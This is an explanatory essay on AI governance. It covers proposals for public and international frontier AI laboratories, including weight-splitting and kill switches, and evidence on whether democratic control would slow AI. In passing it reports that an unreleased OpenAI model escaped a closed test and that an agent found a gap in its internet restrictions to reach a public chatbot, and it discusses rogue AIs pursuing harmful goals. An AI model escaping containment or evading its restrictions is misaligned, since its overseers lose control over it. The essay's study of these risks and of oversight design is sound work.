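The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. At least a quarter of its computing power and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. The rest would go to training large models, applying them to problems such as managing power grids, and designing hardware. Programme directors could fund outside teams with little bureaucracy. By its own standard, the laboratory would succeed even if only a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Work that could help attackers, such as cybersecurity research, would usually stay with in-house teams under tighter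 security.

The laboratory would be publicly owned, with a reasonable amount of public oversight. EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would control it through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts would check its mission and its decisions about scaling up and releasing systems.

But the Centre for Future Generations also wants the laboratory to eventually be able to advance the capabilities of the world's best systems. The laboratory's proposed budget of €10 billion to €12 billion a year is much smaller than Anthropic's roughly $70 billion in commitments for a single year. The think tank answers that DeepSeek did well with relatively little money. If the smaller budget is enough, Europe would add a serious competitor to the race without limiting anyone else. The plan would increase racing most if it succeeded, unless companies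 adopted the laboratory's safety research quickly enough to offset this.

The EU has so far created something much smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that links existing laboratories instead of building a new one. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes it as the Commission's way of keeping von der Leyen's promise. The pilot will receive €107 million, about a third of 1 percent of what the think tank asked for. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* also lists €600 million for scientists to use the planned AI gigafactories. RAISE opened in November 2025. At the end of August 2026, it was still in its pilot phase and looking for members of its academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing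 soon* (2026).

RAISE mostly helps biologists, climate scientists and other researchers use AI, so it is unlikely to affect the race or spread dangerous capabilities. It also funds some research on AI itself. If that money went to studying how existing models work and fail, Europe could improve safety without training its own frontier model.

Italy's Democratic Party wants a larger public center, based on a manifesto by the physicist Giorgio Parisi. In the Il Riformista interview *CERN per l'IA, Bonaldi*, the party's head of innovation, Stefania Bonaldi, complains that a few American and Chinese companies decide how AI works. She calls this a question of power first and of technology second. She mentions estimates that the center would initially cost €700 million to €1 billion a year. That would pay for Apertus's main training run more than 40 times a year, but it wouldn't take control of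 frontier AI away from those companies.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio would give public laboratories the narrower mission of defending people against rogue AIs. He means powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argues that regulation will never stop every careless company, army or criminal from creating one, so humanity needs a "Plan B".

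Bengio proposes independent nonprofit laboratories, with a group of democracies paying most of the cost. He distrusts investors as owners because they would want a larger share of the market, and governments because they might want to dominate other countries or their own opponents. An international organisation would therefore set the laboratories' rules and forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. He would link this organisation to a global body such as the United Nations so that rich countries didn't keep all the power.

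He wants several laboratories in case one of them fails. If one lost control of an AI, or its country became a dictatorship, the others could respond with systems of similar ability. For this to work, the laboratories would have to share their advances with each other but keep many of them secret from everyone else, because an attacker who knew the defenses could plan around them.

Bengio's plan requires the defensive AIs to be smarter than the rogue ones, which would be difficult. The laboratories would have to work at or beyond the frontier, and each would be a target for theft. Sharing their work could also give all their AIs the same hidden flaw, so the backups might fail together. Even a very good defensive AI might not help against an engineered virus that was already spreading.

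Governments have not set up the network. Bengio founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, in 2025, initially with money from private donors. In October 2026 he was among 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed a letter asking for a different kind of institution, a regulator that wouldn't need to build any AI. According to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), it would set standards for containing AI systems across the industry and make serious safety incidents public.

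### One permitted laboratory

In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, wrote that it felt wrong for a few private companies to make decisions that could affect every life on Earth "without democratic oversight", as Futurism reported. He suggested an "Island", a highly secure facility that would be the only legal place to build what he called God-like AI. Hogarth later chaired the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute.

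*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out a similar idea in more detail. The consortium would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove were safe. It would move on to more powerful systems only after it had done this, and would stop if it couldn't. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

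Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on computing power. Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would block larger training runs. Governments would keep a register of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that refused to join.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 computing operations. Apertus used almost seven times as many, so the limit would have banned even that relatively weak model. A government could set a higher limit, but it would still have the problem of using computing power to measure danger.

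If every country obeyed, MAGIC would do more than any other plan to reduce racing and proliferation. It would also create an extraordinary concentration of power. Its scientists would work in isolated groups, could go to prison for revealing secrets, and couldn't take similar jobs after they left. This means they couldn't threaten to leave for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff did when they defeated their board by threatening to join Microsoft.

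*Taking control* (2023), another paper on MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, but leaves it to "world leaders and AI experts" to decide when a new system is safe enough. The public would have to trust them, with no competing laboratory to check their claims against. This may be better than trusting several companies that are racing each other, but it isn't democratic control.

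No government has adopted the plan, and Hausenloy and colleagues didn't try to show that one would. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and no country expected the chemicals to make it militarily dominant.

### How Intelsat shared control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat as a precedent with more commercial and strategic value than CERN. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and managed a worldwide system of communications satellites.

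The United States had a large enough technical lead to build the system alone. But President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race against the Soviet Union, and a network that served poorer countries would also spread American influence. The government feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company. Six of its directors represented telecommunications companies, six represented the general public, and the president appointed the other three.

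Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed a temporary agreement that created Intelsat. Members invested money, earned a return on it and paid for the service they used. Their votes depended on how much they expected to use the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers. Calls to Hawaii therefore helped the United States get 60.1 percent of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but the rules kept it from going below 50.5 percent.

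For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5 percentage points from its partners, which it couldn't get without some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

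COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. In return for so much early control, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to start regional systems. Those systems and fiber-optic cables later competed with Intelsat, and its members privatized it in 2001.

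Forethought thinks much of this could work for AI. A few allies could reach a temporary agreement quickly, give the United States the most votes, require wider support for important decisions and hire companies to do the technical work. The allies would have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, because American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

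Two differences make it risky to expect an international AI laboratory to repeat Intelsat's success. First, Intelsat could tolerate rivals. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it stayed small and harmed nobody, whereas one rival AI project could cause a catastrophe. Second, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate believable. A country that led in AI might use its systems to extend its lead, and would then have little reason to give up votes.

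### MacAskill's international project

The philosopher Will MacAskill turned the Intelsat model into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He admits many of the details are probably wrong, but says writing them down makes the idea easier to criticize.

The project would have nine founding countries, and ownership would determine votes. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

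| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 percent | Yes |
| Every country that obeys the limits on training | 10 percent, half split equally and half by population | Only if it joins |
| Later members | 23 percent, on sale in stages | Countries can vote, but companies and individuals can't |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block a release.

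The draft treaty omits the requirement for the founders' agreement, which is a serious gap. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares could carry votes. If the treaty counted only those, the United States would have 52 of the 77, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone.

The list of major decisions also doesn't include starting a larger training run. The members would adopt a safety policy for development by a two-thirds vote, but within that policy the United States could decide when to train a more powerful system. The founders should have to approve the largest training runs too, for the same reason a public board would need to.

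MacAskill would let private companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, develop the models under contract, and the project would own them. Companies could still train smaller models for themselves, but members would ban training above 10^27 operations unless the project approved it and could check that the new model couldn't automate much of AI research. That limit is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would not affect Apertus or most other public models.

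To stay ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He thinks the extra control is worth it, because a project with a large lead could pause for months at the most dangerous point. If the lead were smaller than expected, though, the world would have faster AI development without the pause.

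### Protecting the weights from the members

MacAskill worries about theft by outsiders and about the United States taking over the project once it has built AGI. He would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders, and he suggests using Shamir's secret sharing to do this.

In a simple version for two people, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each person gets a different point on the line. Together they can draw the line and read the number. One person alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With nine founding countries, the project could use a curve that takes six points to determine and give each country one point, so that any six countries could recover the key to the model but five couldn't.

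This protects a stored model better than a working one. Computers have to decrypt the weights to use them, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where officials might seize a running system. MacAskill therefore also proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. He concedes that the US government might refuse. In a milder version, each country would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

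### Compared with the alternatives

MacAskill compares the project with three other ways of developing AGI.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | More limits on any one country, more legitimacy, a better chance of sharing the benefits and possibly a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could cause delays or dangerous mistakes, and more participants who could leak secrets |
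| Regulated private companies | Probably less racing, more time for safety and better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| A UN-led project | Easier to create, fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and less risk of a Security Council deadlock | Less legitimacy and less chance of including China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

He tentatively prefers the international project, mostly because it could combine a monopoly with limits on the leading country. His main worries are that it would be very unusual, make decisions badly, and concentrate more power than well-regulated companies would.

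In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the proposal, he says he has become more hesitant since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI won't improve itself so explosively, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of controlling it. Either would weaken the case for taking such a large political risk.

The case for an international laboratory seems strongest when the alternative is a US-only project. The other founders would at least have votes, part of the key and perhaps a switch, while a US-only project would answer to one president. Whether the laboratory would also be less risky than private companies depends on how much racing its monopoly would prevent.

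### Enforcing a monopoly

Member governments could enforce the limit within their countries through cloud companies and data center inspections, but enforcement would get harder each year. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds annually, a model that once took 10^27 operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10^25 after four years, less than twice what the Swiss used for Apertus. The project could lower the limit, but it would then have to police university supercomputers and a growing number of ordinary businesses.

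Other countries that obeyed the limit would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all trade in AI and AI-related products.

This might persuade Brazil or Kenya, which have no frontier developers to give up. China has them, and its best open models are only months behind the leading American ones. China could join later and buy shares, but it would have no part of the key and no kill switch. Its leaders would have to believe that a project with an American majority would keep its promises after building the most powerful technology in the world. If they didn't, the ban on trade would give them another reason to hurry, and the project's huge training runs would suggest they had little time.

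A share of the profits could still help, because in the race model teams take more care when they mind less if a rival wins. But China's main fear would probably be military defeat, which money would do little to relieve. Letting Chinese inspectors confirm that the project had paused, or had kept a system out of military use, might do more. The United States would then have to accept foreign inspectors in its most sensitive data centers, which it would probably do only if it was badly frightened of losing control of AI.

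Making China a founder would further reduce the danger of a race, but it would give an authoritarian government a say in the most important decisions and make secrets harder to protect. Forethought suggests a compromise in which a small group of countries has full access to the technology and a wider group has less. That helps with security, but the countries with less access would know that the others could leave them behind.

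### Whose public?

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9 percent of the world's population, and would own 67 percent of the project. India has nearly 18 percent of the world's people, but its reserved share would be about 0.9 percent if every country obeyed the limits, and it would need to join to get a vote. MacAskill acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

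Rikap criticized American nationalization plans for ignoring the people in other countries who had supplied the data. MacAskill's project would pay those people a little but give them almost no control. A UN-led project could give poorer countries more votes, although many of those votes would go to governments that their own citizens can't choose.

Even people in the founding countries would have only indirect influence. A British voter would elect a member of parliament, who would support a government, which would appoint a representative with perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the votes. Much of the evidence would be secret. The treaty could make voters' influence more direct by requiring each country to publish its votes and get its parliament's approval for major decisions, after a committee with security clearances had seen the test results. Parliaments would take longer than ministers to approve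 a new model, but the project's monopoly is supposed to give them that time.

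## Would democratic control slow frontier AI?

Supporters of democratic control often expect it to slow AI down, because ordinary people seem more cautious about AI than the companies that build it. For that to happen, voters would have to want slower development even when it meant giving something up, and governments would have to act on that wish. Even then, the slowdown wouldn't make a difference worldwide if developers elsewhere sped ahead.

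### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in late September and early October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation.

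Gallup surveyed about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025 and asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Eighty percent said yes, and 9 percent preferred speed. The mention of slower development matters because few people will oppose proof of safety when a question doesn't mention a drawback. However, the question also covered data security, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking about stolen passwords rather than uncontrollable AI.

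British opinion looks similar. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, 60 percent favored banning the development of smarter-than-human AI. But concern varies by country. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries that spring, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. In South Korea, which now wants to spend billions of dollars to reach the frontier, only 16 percent were.

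### China, jobs and money

In the same Gallup survey, about four in five Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people must want both strict rules and a US lead. Gallup didn't ask which they would give up if they couldn't have both.

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, came closer in 2024, when it asked American voters to choose between a "careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. About 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question also described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A voter who was afraid of China could have chosen it for that reason, so the poll doesn't show that people would accept falling behind.

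Support also drops when people hear the other side. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause in some AI research, using several versions of the question, and about 60 percent supported it. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then asked a version that mentioned experts' disagreement, and support was 51 percent. A real campaign would expose voters to much more opposition than one sentence in a survey.

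Worries about jobs, by contrast, give voters a reason to favor a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But a slowdown could cost people money too. According to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, AI construction is driving much of America's economic growth. Two days after the November 2026 midterms, the Nasdaq stock index was 11 percent below its record high, partly because investors feared that construction would slow. People who tell pollsters that AI should slow down may change their minds if their retirement savings fall.

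Pollsters have rarely asked whether people would give up a payment from AI companies in exchange for slower progress, but Alaska's oil dividend suggests how attached they might become to one. In 1999, 83 percent of Alaskan voters rejected letting the state spend part of its oil fund's earnings on public services. The vote wasn't about producing less oil, but a government that wanted to pause AI after promising everyone a dividend should expect similar resistance.

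### When people have time to think

Polls mostly record what people think before they have considered a subject. Citizens' assemblies could show whether people keep their views on how fast AI should develop after they have considered it, but most, including Belgium's, haven't asked about this. Meta and Stanford University held a larger forum in 2023, with about 1,500 people from four countries, but it focused on how chatbots should behave.

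The best comparison is a South Korean decision about nuclear power. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel two partly built reactors, but in 2017 he let a group of 471 citizens decide. At the start, 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and discussion, 59.5 percent voted to finish them, though 53 percent wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future. Moon accepted the decision and construction resumed.

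An AI assembly might reach a similar compromise, keeping the models already in use but limiting more powerful ones. It could also let a company finish an expensive training run, as the Koreans allowed their reactors to be completed, even if the danger came from that run.

### Votes against data centers

Americans have had a more direct way to slow AI companies. In the November 2026 midterms, dozens of towns and counties voted on restrictions on data centers, including temporary bans on construction. Redbud Consulting, whose analysis the Associated Press used, tracked 47 local votes in 12 states and found that restrictions won 44 of the 45 with complete results. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a lower count of 41 measures in 10 states, with only one defeat, in Harwood, North Dakota.

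These votes are better evidence than a poll, because towns that turn away a data center can lose tax revenue. But very few people cast them. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from an advocacy outlet, reports 265,967 votes on local moratoria, 77 percent of them for restrictions. It also cites a Gallup poll from March in which 72 percent gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons for their views on data centers. A person can vote against a data center because it would raise their electricity bill and have no opinion on how quickly OpenAI should train its next model.

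In the AP Voter Poll, about three-quarters of voters nationally opposed a new data center in their community, but only about a quarter called AI data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress. An NBC exit poll put the latter figure at 56 percent, but its question covered AI as well as data centers, and the figure included people who called them a "major" factor.

### What the new governors could stop

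Besides winning Congress, Democrats flipped the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) reports that these five states have 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, including 22.8 percent in Texas. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio have promised to pause construction. Governors appoint the officials who oversee grid connections, and they influence the tax breaks that attract developers, so they can do a lot to slow construction without a new law.

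Goldman Sachs warned that moratoria could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and plans to add another 100 next year. If it loses 45 of the planned units, it ends that year with 155. If it keeps adding 55 a year, it reaches 200 about ten months late.

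That might slow frontier AI by much less than ten months. If the company's next big training run needs 60 units, it can still do the run on time by serving fewer customers. In September 2026, OpenAI was short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Under a data center moratorium, a company still chooses which work to cut, and one that fears its rivals will probably protect training.

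Companies can also build elsewhere. Morgan Stanley expects the United States to split into areas that welcome data centers and areas that don't. Moratoria would still cause some delay, because moving a project takes time. But they would have to reverse a boom in which US data center capacity under construction rose 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, despite growing opposition.

### Washington's brakes

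A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress, about 9 percent of the 535 seats, had campaigned for a federal moratorium. Even if all the other Democrats joined them, they would still need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto from Trump, who said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

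Trump has also resisted states' attempts to regulate AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them but leave state rules on data center infrastructure in place. The order therefore left states freer to block a data center than to require safety tests of the models trained there.

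The election still affected the companies. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported two days before the vote that OpenAI was preparing a campaign for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful AI systems. The company also planned to offer communities more say over data centers, which it wanted to rename "AI compute campuses". It published its promises to communities two days after the vote. OpenAI may sincerely want speed limits, but it was also trying to influence the laws that a less friendly Congress might write.

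### What the nuclear votes stopped

Several European countries have let voters decide on nuclear power, another dangerous technology. In November 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to open a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Opponents won with 50.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Some of them were probably voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. The plant never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power that December.

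Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. All three options would eventually have ended nuclear power, but the two slower ones, which let the country finish and use 12 reactors, together won 58 percent of the vote. Six reactors were running at the time, and six more started by 1985. Parliament set a 2010 deadline for closing all 12 but later abandoned it, and the six that started after the vote are still operating.

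Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl, and in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The first vote led the government to close the country's last plants by 1990. In 1987, about 72 percent also voted to stop the state electricity company, Enel, from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. Parliament later changed the law, and in 2006 Enel bought control of a Slovak company that owned nuclear reactors.

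| Vote | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | A finished plant and all later nuclear power in the country | Reactors in neighboring countries |
| Sweden, 1980 | Plans for more than 12 reactors, for decades | Completion of the 12, six of which still run |
| Italy, 1987 | Italy's own nuclear plants | Imports of nuclear electricity and, later, Enel's investment abroad |
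| Italy, 2011 | The government's plan to build new plants | Imports, and political support for nuclear power, which led to a new government bill in 2025 |

Other democracies built nuclear plants quickly. France announced a huge nuclear program in 1974 without a referendum or a vote in parliament, and had more than 50 reactors by 1990. Public ownership helped France move faster, because the state-owned company that built the reactors, Électricité de France, could build the same designs repeatedly with the government's support.

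The referendums worked best when they blocked a building in the voters' own country, and three of the four followed a frightening accident abroad. Voters could also accept the result because their countries could import electricity. A country that banned frontier training could similarly import AI services, but its ban would protect it less than Austria's did. Austria's vote removed the risk of an accident at Zwentendorf, whereas a catastrophic AI system trained abroad could harm a country as easily as one trained at home.

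### The companies' own pauses

So far, AI companies have slowed their own training more directly than any voters have. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped a closed test. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on August 28.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after another breach, in which an AI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, but Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

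On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

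Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. It had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could get the company into legal trouble, so it probably did move the date. But it released two upgraded models on November 9, so the delay hadn't yet lost it much business.

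The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September could make future pauses easier to verify by checking the records of when training started and stopped. These evaluators are outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. They would be more useful to the public if they could publish their findings without the company's permission.

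The companies can act faster than voters, stopping a training run within hours, and they know about dangers that the public learns of weeks later, if ever. But their pauses have been short, and they can end them whenever they like. According to Fortune, Anthropic said in June that it would support a broader pause only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Any one of those laboratories could prevent that pause by refusing. Amodei now says only a law can make every company comply.

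### How a speed limit might work

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross certain thresholds until researchers were better at understanding and monitoring AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

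Perplexity is convenient for one company to use but hard to write into a law, partly because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 64. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 64. The other splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 8, so its perplexity is 8 even though it predicts the word no better. A regulator could correct for this by measuring predictions per character on the same text. As Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity also misses what a model gains from reasoning at length before it answers.

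Amodei wants Congress to limit how quickly companies can use AI to build better AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

The wait would have its largest effect when AI research was accelerating most. If each generation takes 180 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 50 percent. If AI cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen the cycle from 30 days to 120. Anthropic's 14-day wait would extend it only to 44. The real effect would be smaller because companies could keep working with their older models during the wait.

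These proposals need someone to enforce them. Amodei would let authorities stop training and internal use as well as public release. OpenAI had planned to push for mandatory safeguards, but Webtekno notes that a November 30 essay by Altman and Brockman doesn't mention government intervention. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators. He also thinks the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. An elected legislature could reduce both dangers by setting the limits in public and requiring regular votes to renew them.

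### Would someone else speed up?

Anthropic's main American competitors didn't have to wait for it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that delays for six weeks can lose much of its lead. A law that covered them all would remove this problem within the United States.

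A 90-day wait for new American models wouldn't cover Chinese developers. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the wait delayed each American model by the full 90 days and China had no similar rule, two generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could keep doing other research and Chinese companies would have fewer American advances to copy. Export controls on chips could also help preserve the lead.

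Chinese public opinion is unlikely to slow China's developers. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. But even if the public wanted to slow AI development, the government wouldn't have to comply. The government might still slow it out of fear of losing control of AI, or under an agreement with the United States that both countries could verify. American voters can't bring about such an agreement alone, though they can support it.

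### Slowing training without blocking use

Many people who want slower frontier development also want better medicine and useful chatbots. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless you can turn the engine off.

Voters could easily end up restricting AI that benefits them while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged. They see data centers, layoffs and chatbots in their children's schools, and can pressure local officials to restrict them, but they don't see training runs. A city might ban AI from its hospitals and lose a tool that finds tumors, while a company elsewhere trains a model that can design weapons.

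Voters can restrict new uses of a technology without giving up existing ones if the ballot separates the two questions. On the same day in 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants and rejected a phase-out of existing ones. An AI law could similarly limit the training of more powerful models while letting hospitals and schools use models already tested. Amodei wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it. If Congress required them to publish a version of that assessment before training began, voters would learn about the training run in time to object.
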